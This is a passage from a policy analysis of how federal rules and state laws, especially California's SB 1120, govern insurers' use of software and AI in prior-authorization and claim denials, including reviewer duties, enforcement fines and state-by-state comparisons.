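The inspector general's earlier review avoided this problem by sampling denials whether or not anyone had appealed them. It estimated that 13% of denials in 2019 were wrong. Plans overturned more than 80% of appealed denials that year, so the overturn rate greatly overstated how often they were wrong. But patients appealed only 7.5% of denials, so plans reversed about 6% of all denials. If the two sets of figures are comparable, which they are only roughly, more than half of the wrong denials were never corrected.

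Appeal rules also differ between types of insurance. KFF found that the overturn rate in 2025 was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends denials that a plan upholds to an outside reviewer, which may make its plans more willing to reverse them first. Its higher overturn rate therefore doesn't prove that its initial reviews are worse.

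### Before and after January 2024

KFF's figures, with the 2023 overturn rate as reported by AHA (2025), show little sign of fewer denials after the 2023 rule, or of fewer reversals among the denials that patients appealed. We might have expected both if the rule had made first reviews more careful.

| Medicare Advantage prior authorization | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 49.8 million | 52.8 million |
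| Denied in full or in part | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 81.7% | 80.7% |

The denial rate rose in the rule's first year, but 2023 may have been a low year, since the rate was already 7.4% in 2022. Some insurers had also stopped requiring authorization for services they nearly always approved, or had exempted doctors with good records. These changes raise the denial rate without adding denials, because they remove easy approvals from the total. They can't fully explain the increase, though, because the number of denials rose by more than a quarter while requests rose by 6%.

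None of this proves that the rule failed. Denials might have risen further without it. The national figures also combine cheap scans with months in hospital, so they wouldn't show whether an insurer had become more careful about nursing facilities and stricter about everything else.

The 2025 figures differ sharply from the earlier national rates, but the two are not directly comparable. In 2025, the six largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests and 10% of expedited ones, and the overturn rate fell to 67%. These figures come from a new reporting system and are averages weighted by each insurer's membership. The earlier rates count every request equally, which affects the comparison considerably.

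In 2024, UnitedHealth received about one request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received three per member and denied 4.2%. If each had ten million members, together they would have denied 2.54 million of 40 million requests, or 6.4%. Averaging the two denial rates by membership instead would give 8.5%.

The method therefore probably explains part of the jump from 7.7% to 12%. Part may be real, since UnitedHealth's rate rose from 12.8% of all requests in 2024 to 17% of standard requests in 2025. The fall in the overturn rate is equally hard to interpret. In the 2025 data, insurers' overturn rates ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene, so the average depends heavily on how each insurer is weighted.

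### Proposals since the memo

In November 2024, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2024) proposed adding AI safeguards to the regulations. Plans would have had to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved, and ensure that any AI they used complied with existing bans on discrimination. CMS finalized other parts of the proposal in April 2025 but left these safeguards out. They would have done little about hurried reviews, because they dealt with discrimination and set no standard for how a clinician should check a program's recommendation. The reviewer requirement and the 2024 memo did not depend on the safeguards.

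More detailed data may come sooner than new limits on software. In 2026 CMS began a pilot to collect prior authorization figures for each plan and type of service, and it expects to require them from all plans in 2027. The inspector general has recommended that CMS also collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. CMS could then see a contractor's unusual denial rate without waiting for a special investigation. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists as open, with an update due on 7 December 2026.

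The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, a bill in Congress, would modernize prior authorization in Medicare Advantage and increase oversight of the tools plans use to make coverage decisions, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers for older people. The bill was still pending in August 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

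## California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, wrote into statute limits on software similar to those CMS had set in a memo that it could withdraw. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) described the law as a ban on denials made solely by AI, which is roughly its effect. But California already required a licensed clinician to make medical denials, and the more important change for rubber-stamping is a short phrase about how that clinician must decide.

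### What was already law

The older rule is section 1367.01(e) of the Health and Safety Code, which patients are using against Cigna over PxDx. It provides that "no individual" may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity except a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues. The Insurance Code contains a nearly identical rule, because California divides its health insurers between two regulators. The Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) oversees "health care service plans", and the Department of Insurance oversees the rest.

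Subdivision (e) left two gaps. A computer program isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so an insurer could have argued that the rule restricted its unlicensed employees but not its software. This argument might have failed, since Judge Drozd let the California claim against Cigna proceed on the allegation that an algorithm was issuing the denials. The rule also specifies who must decide but not what that person must do, so a doctor who signs without reading still meets the licensing requirement.

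The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) added subdivision (k) to section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code and a matching provision to the Insurance Code. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds. A licensed clinician must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

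The ban covers denials based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. That phrase refers to the reason for the denial, not to how much the software contributed to it. An insurer therefore can't let software issue a partly medical denial by adding an administrative reason. But a clinician may still rely heavily on a program's recommendation, provided that the clinician also reviews and considers the three things on the list.

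It is less clear whether the duty to review and consider applies at a plan that uses no software. The sentence stating the duty isn't limited to plans that use software, but it is in a subdivision about software. If the duty doesn't apply at such a plan, only subdivision (e) would govern a doctor there who signs whatever a nurse recommends.

### What the software must do

Subdivision (k) applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to review medical necessity, whether the review happens before, during or after care. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would not help it here. An insurer is responsible for the software used by any company it works through, so it can't avoid the rule by sending requests to a contractor such as EviCore.

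The tool must base its determination on the patient's medical history, the circumstances the treating doctor presented, and other relevant information in the record, "as applicable". It must not rely solely on a "group dataset". The statute doesn't define this term, which presumably means data about other patients. The tool also must not replace clinicians' decisions or discriminate unlawfully. The insurer must describe the tool's use and oversight in its written policies, let regulators inspect it, and periodically review and revise it to improve its accuracy.

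The group dataset rule would prohibit a program that ended every hip-fracture stay on day 17. It probably wouldn't prohibit a model that looks up similar past patients, since choosing them requires some facts about the new patient. But a model can use individual facts and still give a bad answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis prepared for legislators, describes a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Asthmatics in the data had died less often than other patients, but only because hospitals routinely gave them extra care. The recommendation was dangerous even though the model used a true and relevant fact from each patient's history, as SB 1120 would require.

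The statute also requires insurers to review the tool's accuracy, but it sets no schedule or measure and doesn't require them to publish the results. An insurer might measure accuracy by how often its doctors agree with the tool, and the tool would then score well even if they agreed only because they were in a hurry.

Under another clause, the tool must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient. If the clause is read literally, a single wrongful denial that began with a software recommendation would break the law, even if a doctor had reviewed it carefully. A regulator is unlikely to enforce the clause that way, but could use it when the harm is obvious and the careless review is hard to prove.

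### How the bill changed

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 1120 in February 2024. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill and called it the "Physicians Make Decisions Act". The Senate passed an early version 37–0, and the Assembly's health committee approved it 16–0.

Three insurance trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They wrote that insurers had used automated tools for years, never relied on them in isolation, and had health professionals monitor them. Their main complaint was about a clause that would have required the reviewer to work in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor. They argued that this went well beyond existing law and would raise costs. (The committee's synopsis describes them as opposing a clinician's final approval altogether, but the letter it quotes doesn't go that far.)

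The final text adopts the insurers' position on specialties. It requires only that the reviewer be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", the same test as in subdivision (e). A cancer specialist's request can therefore go to a general physician whom the plan considers competent. This makes reviewers easier to find, but a generalist may need longer to read an oncology file properly.

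Legislators amended the bill seven times. In the version before the committee in July 2024, the clinician had to decide "by considering" the doctor's recommendation and "based on" the patient's history and circumstances. The final version requires "reviewing and considering" all three. A court could reasonably give "reviewing" some weight, because it suggests looking at the material itself, whereas a clinician could claim to have considered a recommendation after reading a one-line summary. The final version also added the direct ban on denials by software and the rule about group datasets.

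Other changes made the bill weaker. An earlier draft required policies that would "establish accountability" for a tool's performance and outcomes, but legislators replaced that requirement with the periodic review. The July version also barred tools from discriminating on traits including "expected length of life" and "degree of medical dependency". The statute now forbids only discrimination that violates state or federal law. The list of traits could have caused trouble for models that forecast how much nursing care a patient will need, since dependency is close to what they predict.

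The committee's analysis cited the lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict as an example of the problem. The patients in that case were in Medicare Advantage plans, and the DMHC does not apply SB 1120 to those plans.

### Whose "determination"?

The statute requires the tool to base "its determination" on individual clinical information. The next paragraph allows only a licensed clinician to make a "determination of medical necessity". If software can't determine medical necessity, it is unclear which determination the first rule covers.

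The law's reference to a tool's "determination" comes from one of the July amendments, which the committee called clarifying. An earlier draft required the tools themselves to "be based upon" individual information, and the amendment replaced that wording with "the tool bases its determination on". Legislators later strengthened the clinician's role but kept the reference to the tool's determination. The ban on software denials prevails over the list of requirements for the tool because it applies "notwithstanding" that list.

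"Determination" could mean any output of the tool, including a score or a recommendation to deny, or only the decisions a tool may make without a clinician, which would be approvals. The difference matters for a program that recommends denials from billing codes alone. On the broad reading, the recommendation itself violates the law, even if a doctor then reads the whole record, while on the narrow reading the insurer can use the program as long as a doctor reviews the case. The broad reading seems better, since the paragraph covers every tool that an insurer uses for utilization review, and a rule about individual data would do little good if it protected only patients whose requests are approved. But an insurer could argue from the words "as applicable" that a simple check of codes needs no medical history.

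The second problem is whether software may approve care on its own. Deciding that an MRI is medically necessary is also a determination of medical necessity, so the law, read literally, could bar software from approving one. The bill's history gives this reading some support. The July version reserved a "denial, delay, or modification" for a clinician, while the final version reserves a "determination", which is broader. The California Medical Association wanted a clinician to have final approval of "any utilization review decisions" that AI made or assisted. The committee's summary described physician supervision of AI-based decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" care.

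SB 1120 probably allows automatic approvals. The sentence about determinations refers back to subdivision (e), which restricts only denials and modifications. Another subdivision provides for approvals by "health plan personnel" without requiring a licence. The list of things software may not do also omits approvals, which would be strange if legislators had wanted to forbid them.

The DMHC also reads the clinician requirement as not applying to approvals. *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (2024), its letter to the plans it oversees, describes the requirement as covering "denials, delays and/or modifications" and does not mention approvals. This reading is also more practical, since automatic approvals leave doctors more time for doubtful cases.

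The ban on "delay" probably still lets a plan adjust how many requests its software approves. Section 1367.01 elsewhere treats a delay as a decision that the plan must explain in writing, like a denial, so the word more likely refers to a decision to postpone care than to time spent in a queue. On a broader reading, software arguably delays care whenever it sends a request to a reviewer instead of approving it. EviCore's "dial" would then be unlawful in California, and so would almost any program that sorts requests.

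### Thirty seconds with a file

Suppose a doctor asks a health plan to cover an MRI scan of a patient's knee and sends seven pages of notes, including a list of eight physical therapy sessions on page six. A program finds no physical therapy in the notes, recommends a denial and drafts the letter. A physician at the plan opens the file and signs the letter thirty seconds later.

A health plan must decide an ordinary request within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. It must then tell the doctor within 24 hours and write to the patient within two business days. If the patient has already received the care, the plan has 30 days.

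To establish a violation, the DMHC would have to show that the plan denied the scan on medical grounds, and either that the signer was not a competent licensed clinician or that this person did not review and consider what the law requires. The denial letter would establish the grounds, and licensing records would show whether the signer had a licence. The hardest part would be proving that the signer did not review and consider what the law requires. In thirty seconds, at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the physician could have read 120 words, far less than seven pages. But the statute doesn't require the reviewer to read every page, and thirty seconds is sometimes enough, for example if the treating doctor's one-page note said that the request was an accidental duplicate.

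The best evidence that a physician failed to review a file might come from the plan's denial letters rather than from the time spent on the review. Each letter must explain the clinical reasons for the denial and describe the criteria the plan used. If the letter gives a lack of physical therapy as the reason, but page six of the file shows that the patient had it, an investigator can show that the decision was wrong. This doesn't prove that the physician failed to review the file, because a careful reader can miss a line. The same mistake by the same physician in twenty files would be much more persuasive.

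The insurer's computer logs, if it keeps them, could provide the missing evidence. If a log shows that the physician opened only the program's summary, the plan would have to make the weak, though not hopeless, argument that reading a summary of the history counts as reviewing the history. If the log shows that page six was on the screen for twenty seconds, the physician can say that she looked at the page but missed the entry, and the DMHC would have trouble proving otherwise. SB 1120 makes the software open to inspection, but it doesn't require the plan to record when a reviewer opened a file, which pages appeared, or how often the reviewer rejected the program's advice.

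A record of many denials would help the DMHC more than a single case. If the logs showed that a physician had signed 2,000 denials at thirty seconds each, or 120 an hour, and had never disagreed with the program, the plan would struggle to explain how each patient's circumstances had affected the result. The agency might need such a pattern because Judge Drozd's remarks were about 1.2 seconds, and a court might view thirty seconds differently.

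A denial sent to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so an investigator would know whom to question. The letter to the patient does not need to include the name. The treating doctor could also call the reviewer and point to evidence supporting a denied scan. This might get the scan approved long before any investigation, if the doctor has time to call and the reviewer is willing to look again.

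One of the older rules in section 1367.01 covers treatment that is already under way. A plan can't discontinue that care until it has notified the treating doctor and that doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. This gives hospital patients some protection even if the plan's physician barely reviewed the case before signing the denial. Patients still waiting for a service, such as a knee scan, have no equivalent protection.

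If the DMHC finds a violation, its director can impose a penalty "for each failure" after giving the plan notice and a chance for a hearing. Section 1367.01 doesn't set an amount, so the penalty for signing denials in batches depends largely on whether the director treats the bad process as one failure or counts thousands of bad denials separately. A wilful violation by a plan under the DMHC is also a crime.

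The DMHC must check compliance during its periodic on-site survey of each plan and discuss the results in its report. An inspector who read a sample of denials and their notes could find mistakes without waiting for a complaint. But California law requires these surveys only once every three years, so some plans may not yet have had one since SB 1120 took effect. The matching Insurance Code section has no survey requirement. It requires insurers to file their review policies with the commissioner, whereas plans under the DMHC must submit theirs for approval.

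### What regulators have asked for

In its letter of 20 December 2024, the DMHC gave plans until 21 March 2025 to show how they would comply. Each plan had to disclose whether it or its contractors used software to review medical necessity, name those contractors, and explain what the software did. Plans that used such software had to affirm that they would meet each requirement in subdivision (k), including that clinicians would review and consider the individual case. They also had to submit their updated policies.

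The agency can now see which plans use software and through which companies, information that Medicare's inspector general has had to ask CMS to collect. It learns much less about the reviews themselves, because the letter did not request average review times, the number of cases per physician, or how often physicians overruled the software. A plan whose doctors sign each decision in thirty seconds could have completed the filing without an obviously false statement, at least if it believed that this counted as reviewing.

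Plans that reported no such tools did not have to give the affirmations. Contra Costa Health Plan, a county plan, says in its policy that neither it nor the entities it works through use AI, an algorithm or any other software tool to review medical necessity. This sentence follows the DMHC's question almost word for word. It may well be accurate, but "other software tool" is so broad that a plan would have to review medical necessity largely by hand for the statement to be true.

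SB 1120 applies to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals. The state had not obtained them when the DMHC wrote to plans. In its letter, the DMHC told Medi-Cal plans that they "will be required to demonstrate compliance" until the approvals arrived. A "not" seems to be missing, since the statute makes the duty depend on the approvals.

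### Fines since 2025

No penalty published up to November 2026 appears to be based on SB 1120's rules for software. The closest case is from September 2025, when California fined Cigna $500,000. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *12 payers recently fined by states*, investigators found that Cigna had broken California's rules on utilization review, because it refused claims on medical grounds when no physician had used clinical judgment to decide them.

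That finding could rest entirely on the older rule in subdivision (e). Becker's doesn't say what software was used, if any, or whether a physician signed without judging the case or took no part at all. If a physician did sign, the fine is good evidence that a regulator can punish rubber-stamping without a minimum review time. The amount is less impressive, since Cigna once expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it denied, and at that rate $500,000 equals the savings from roughly 3,700 denials.

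Most of California's other recent fines were for delays and poor handling of complaints. The examples below come from the same list, Becker's Payer Issues' *7 recent payer fines from states*, and two announcements by the regulator, DMHC (2026) and DMHC's *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000 for delaying resolution* (2026).

| Date | Insurer | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Anthem Blue Cross (Medi-Cal) | $550,000 | Carrying out an independent review decision late |
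| September 2025 | Cigna | $500,000 | Medical denials without a physician's clinical judgment |
| December 2025 | UnitedHealthcare | $475,000 | Delays involving independent review decisions |
| January 2026 | Anthem Blue Cross | $15 million | Longstanding failures in handling complaints |
| February 2026 | Health Net | $1.3 million | Mishandling payment disputes with doctors and hospitals |
| September 2026 | Blue Shield of California | $800,000 | Delays in resolving complaints |

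In November 2026 the DMHC also fined Blue Cross of California for failing to provide timely behavioural care to a ten-year-old (Velie, 2026, *California fines insurance company for not arranging out-of-network treatment*). The pattern of fines for delays may partly reflect what is easiest to prove, since two dates on a letter can show that a plan was late but not that a doctor considered a patient's history.

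In the $15 million Anthem case, the DMHC also accused Anthem of failing to include appropriate licensed professionals in its quality assurance work, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In another recent matter, the agency stressed that staffing shortages do not excuse violations. It would presumably also reject a lack of doctors as an excuse for thirty-second reviews.

### Independent medical review

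California calls its external review of medical denials "independent medical review". The insurers' associations cited this process in 2024 when they argued that a stricter rule about reviewers was unnecessary.

The results of outside doctors' reviews would be a good test of SB 1120. If the law has made insurers' first reviews more careful, outside doctors should be reversing a smaller share of the denials that reach them. There is no good before-and-after comparison yet, so it is unknown whether this has happened. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because insurers can also lower the rate by reversing weak denials themselves before they reach an outside doctor. Comparing denials that began with a software recommendation with other denials would help. But an insurer has to disclose its use of software in its written policies, not in the denial letter, so the patient and the outside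 doctor may never know whether software was involved.

Patients who win the review may still have to wait for care. Anthem's Medi-Cal plan was fined in April 2025 for failing to carry out a review decision within the required five days, which delayed approval of the patient's care by 59 days.

### Later bills

California legislators have kept working on prior authorization and AI in medicine, but they don't seem to have rewritten the reviewer rule. AB 512, a prior authorization bill introduced in 2025, would have amended section 1367.01 again, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*. In June 2026, Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01* still listed SB 1120 as the latest amendment.

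SB 1120 requires a competent licensed clinician to consider each patient individually, but it does not stop an insurer from setting a quota that leaves thirty seconds per patient. AB 1979, a 2026 bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association, covers software that advises clinicians who treat patients. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the July version, which would require hospitals, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when they use such software. SB 1120 gives insurers no comparable duty towards their own reviewers.

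## Other state laws: what each asks of the reviewer

At least 13 states besides California have passed laws on how health insurers use software or review denials. They differ most in how much the reviewer must do. Washington copied SB 1120's duty to review and consider the patient's history almost word for word, while Arizona and Utah require "independent medical judgment". Several others mainly forbid insurers to deny care based on software output alone, and Georgia requires only that a clinician "participates" in the review.

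### Counting the states

Published counts of states with such laws range from four to more than a dozen. The Kansas Legislative Research Department names four that acted in 2025: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* counts six by adding Connecticut and California. KFF counted nine in April 2026. Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists those nine as Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) names 13 states and mentions Indiana separately.

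The last two counts can be reconciled. KFF left out Connecticut and Arizona, the latter presumably because its law never mentions AI. Iowa's governor signed that state's bill on 13 May, too late for KFF's count, and Colorado's and Georgia's bills were probably also signed too late. Adding those five states to KFF's nine gives the 14 that RISE Health mentions.

The figure of 14 counts recent laws, not states that require a clinician. New York, for example, requires a clinical peer (a clinician in the same profession and specialty as the treating provider) to make every medical denial, but its law doesn't mention AI, according to the *State AI Health Tracker*. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 29 laws in 20 states in 2026 alone, but that total includes laws on chatbots and other uses of AI in health care.

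Indiana's law and one of Illinois's two laws cover downcoding, which is when an insurer pays a claim at a lower billing code than the doctor submitted. For example, it might pay for a long visit about a complicated problem as if it were a short, routine one. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding on the basis of AI alone without a health professional's review. From 2028, Illinois will require a human to check every downcoded claim against the American Medical Association's billing guidelines. These rules mostly protect doctors' income. Illinois's older law is closer to California's because it lets only a clinical peer deny care as medically unnecessary.

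### What the software may not do

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) contains a typical sole-basis rule. An "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" cannot be the only basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so Cigna, which says PxDx involves no AI, could argue that the rule would not apply to PxDx.

Texas has a stricter rule. SB 815, as enacted, forbids an insurer's reviewers from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". It is less clear whether the system may recommend a denial.

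An earlier version of Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), which a Senate committee approved by 9 votes to 2, prohibited using software to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. Legislators cut the list down to "make", which left it unclear whether software may still recommend a denial. An insurer could say that they deliberately left recommendations legal. A patient's lawyer could reply that the word "partly" in the final act has to mean something, and that a program that picks the reasons and drafts the letter has made part of the denial even if a doctor signs it. The final act still defines an automated decision system to include software that only suggests or recommends, but this doesn't settle the question, because the same definition also determines which systems the state insurance commissioner can audit.

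Summaries of the Texas law therefore disagree. The Kansas researchers write that insurers may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection. That seems too strict, since the ban covers denials, not automatic approvals. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes a ban on automated denials "without human oversight", which seems too lenient because it omits the word "partly". The committee's version also required a physician in the same or a similar specialty to make the denial. The final act dropped that requirement and doesn't specify a reviewer, although the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) interprets it to mean that a qualified human must decide.

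Maryland's HB 820 follows California more closely. In the version the House amended in February 2025, published as Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), no AI, algorithm or other software tool may "deny, delay or modify" care or replace the clinician whom existing law requires. The insurer must also review each tool's performance every quarter, while California requires this only "periodically".

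Georgia's *Senate Bill 444* is more permissive and expressly allows AI to "participate in decision-making processes". Software may not issue a denial until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", and it may never supersede that peer's judgment. RISE Health summarizes this as requiring a licensed provider's "review and approval", but the bill doesn't mention approval. A peer who glances at a nurse's summary has arguably participated. The ban on superseding the peer's judgment also does little to prevent rubber-stamping, because the software overrides nothing when the peer simply agrees with it.

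### What the reviewer must do

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) does not mention software, although Fox News reported that it would make denials by computer illegal. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request on medical grounds, its medical director must "individually review the denial", exercise independent medical judgment and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The rule therefore applies equally to recommendations from a predictive model, a code list like PxDx or a nurse. Debby Day's colleagues at Cigna, who pasted nurses' wording into their decisions, would have struggled to comply.

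An earlier House version of the Arizona bill banned AI denials outright and made it "unprofessional conduct" for a health care provider to deny care without an individual review. That could have put the reviewer's own licence at risk, which a doctor would probably take more seriously than a fine on the employer. The final law has neither provision and sets no penalty of its own.

Arizona also stopped requiring the medical director to sign the written denial, in a separate law that took effect in September 2025. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, insurers must still keep an internal record of which director was responsible. Together, the two laws replace the signature with a duty to think, which is much harder to check.

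The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) borrows Arizona's wording but adds an exception. The person who denies a request must either know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. Someone who consults a specialist does not have to exercise independent medical judgment but still may not rely solely on anyone's recommendation. The clause doesn't require a licence for the first denial, but on appeal a physician's request must go to another physician, or to a physician or pharmacist if it concerns a drug.

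The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires a licensed physician or other health professional to evaluate the request "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Unlike SB 1120, it puts this duty in a paragraph that applies whether or not the insurer uses software. The bill passed both chambers with no votes against it.

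Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee* (2026) cites Cigna's 1.2-second reviews as a reason for the bill, SB 5395. But the bill covers prior authorization, so it mostly wouldn't apply to a system like Cigna's PxDx, which handled bills for past care. Arizona's law covers denials of both prior authorization and claims for past care.

Nebraska requires prior authorization denials to be made by a physician, or by a clinical peer if the request came from a non-physician. The reviewer must have suitable training and work under a medical director. Under the bill, the physician has to consider all known clinical aspects of the case, including the relevant medical records, only if the denial is appealed, and most denials are not.

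The Alabama Legislature's *House Insurance Reported Substitute for SB63* (2026) has an unusual standard for competence. It requires the clinician to be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's specific clinical issues. This is sensible, because a good doctor may not know why a model reached its conclusion. But a competent reviewer may still not have time to evaluate the recommendation.

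Iowa allows AI to do the initial review but not to be the sole basis for a decision to deny, delay or downgrade a medical request. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* counts changing an urgent request to a standard one as a downgrade, so AI alone can't make that change to give the insurer more time. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the denial, and the insurer must give the requesting provider a written attestation of that person's qualifications.

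Colorado's HB 1139 has perhaps the widest reach. According to RISE Health, it covers insurers and companies that manage drug benefits or behavioural health care, and requires a qualified professional to review a medical denial before it goes out.

| State and bill | In effect | Limit on software | Who must review | Reviewer's duty | Records and reports | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | None specific to software | Medical director | Independent medical judgment | Record of the responsible director, under a separate rule | Insurance department |
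| Texas SB 815 | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 | Stricter: may not make a denial even partly | Not specified in the act | None added | Review criteria in the denial letter | Commissioner may audit at any time |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Stricter: may not deny, delay or modify care | Clinician required by existing law | None added | Quarterly report on software used in denials | Commissioner may inspect tools |
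| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | Sole-basis rule | Physician, or peer of a non-physician | Make the decision under a medical director | Public disclosure of AI use | Insurance department may audit at any time |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 2026 | Sole-basis rule | Physician or other competent professional | Make the decision; be able to evaluate the AI's advice | Disclosure of AI use; annual certification | Insurance department may investigate and discipline |
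| Colorado HB 1139 | January 2027 | Must weigh the patient's own history | Qualified professional | Review the denial before it goes out | Periodic accuracy audits | State insurance regulator |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | No denial before a human review | Clinical peer | "Participate"; software may not override the peer | No AI disclosure | Insurance commissioner |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | Sole-basis rule | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Make the decision | Written reasons; attestation of qualifications | State insurance regulator |
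| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | No sole reliance on any recommendation | Person who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Independent medical judgment, unless a specialist is consulted | Disclosure of AI use; decision times | Insurance department |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Sole-basis rule | Licensed physician or health professional | Review and consider the individual case | Share of denials aided by AI; response times; reviewer's credentials | Commissioner may audit |

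### One denial under four laws

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover an overnight sleep study in a laboratory. The patient has heart failure, which can make the cheaper home test unreliable, but the notes mention the heart failure only on page four. A program finds a code for suspected sleep apnea on page one, applies a guideline that makes home tests the default, recommends a denial and drafts the letter. The insurer's physician checks the code, confirms that home tests are the default for it, and signs after forty seconds.

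This denial would probably be lawful under a sole-basis rule like Nebraska's. The physician looked at a diagnosis code and a guideline, so the insurer can say that the program's output was not the only basis for the denial, even though the program had already used the same code and guideline.

Arizona's rule gives the patient a better argument. The physician confirmed that the program had applied the guideline correctly but never asked whether the guideline suited this patient. That looks more like checking the program's work than exercising independent medical judgment. The insurer would reply that the physician exercised judgment by following a respected guideline. Arizona's regulator might well win, but it would first have to find out what the physician had looked at, and HB 2175 doesn't require the insurer to keep a record of that.

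In Washington, the regulator could ask more narrowly whether the reviewer had reviewed the patient's clinical history, as the law requires. That history included heart failure. If a log shows that nobody opened page four, the regulator doesn't need to decide what counts as independent judgment.

In Texas, the denial might be illegal even if the physician had read all four pages, because the program chose the reasons and wrote the letter. Whether that counts as "partly" making the denial is still unsettled.

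None of these laws guarantees the right decision. A physician who read about the heart failure, considered it and still chose the home test would have satisfied both Arizona's and Washington's rules, and the patient would have had to appeal.

### Review time, caseloads and records

No enacted state law appears to set a minimum review time, limit how many cases a reviewer may decide, or require insurers to record how long each review took. But several require insurers to report how long patients wait for a decision. Utah requires the average and median time between receiving a request and deciding it, and Washington requires the average response time in hours.

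Washington also shortened insurers' deadlines to three calendar days, excluding holidays, for a standard electronic request and one day for an urgent one. Nebraska allows seven days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but treats a request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. Automatic approval helps patients whose requests would otherwise sit in a queue. It also gives an insurer with a backlog a reason to issue a hurried denial on the last day, since missing the deadline would mean paying for the care.

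Nebraska comes closest to regulating the pressure on reviewers. Its law bans paying a review company based on how many denials it issues, and bans any incentive or penalty for a reviewer based on how many they issue or uphold. But the law would probably allow a productivity score like Cigna's, which counted approvals as well as denials.

Reports on the use of AI could be more revealing. Maryland's insurers must state every quarter whether software was used in making their denials, and Washington's must report the percentage of denials "aided by" AI. Neither phrase is precise. If a language model summarizes the file and a doctor then denies the request, the model has presumably aided the denial. If a model does not approve a request and sends it to a doctor, as EviCore's does, who denies it, an insurer could say the model only sorted the queue. Two insurers with identical systems could therefore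 report very different percentages.

SB 5395 already lets Washington's commissioner request additional information from insurers that report these data, which could include the number of reviewers and their median time per denial. Dividing denials by reviewers would at least show which companies have implausible caseloads. In Maryland, a 2026 law, HB 1563, lets the commissioner investigate significant increases in an insurer's denials, according to RISE Health. Such an investigation could reveal a change in a setting like EviCore's "dial", which a check of signatures would miss.

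Of the bills that failed, Louisiana's *SB No. 246*, which the state Senate withdrew on 28 May 2026, came nearest to requiring useful records. The engrossed version would have required insurers to tell patients and the state when AI had played any part in a decision, and to document the extent, presumably of AI's role. According to a summary by the Louisiana Legislature, a licensed physician would also have had to sign every denial, and patients who appealed could have obtained copies of all relevant documents about the software. Those documents might have shown that the program had overlooked a page of the patient's file, but not necessarily how long the physician spent on the file.

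### Florida and other unfinished bills

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would restrict the use of AI in processing insurance claims and let a state regulator inspect the algorithms, as KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* reported in early 2026. Florida is not on RISE Health's later list of states with such laws, so it has evidently not passed a requirement for human review of claim denials.

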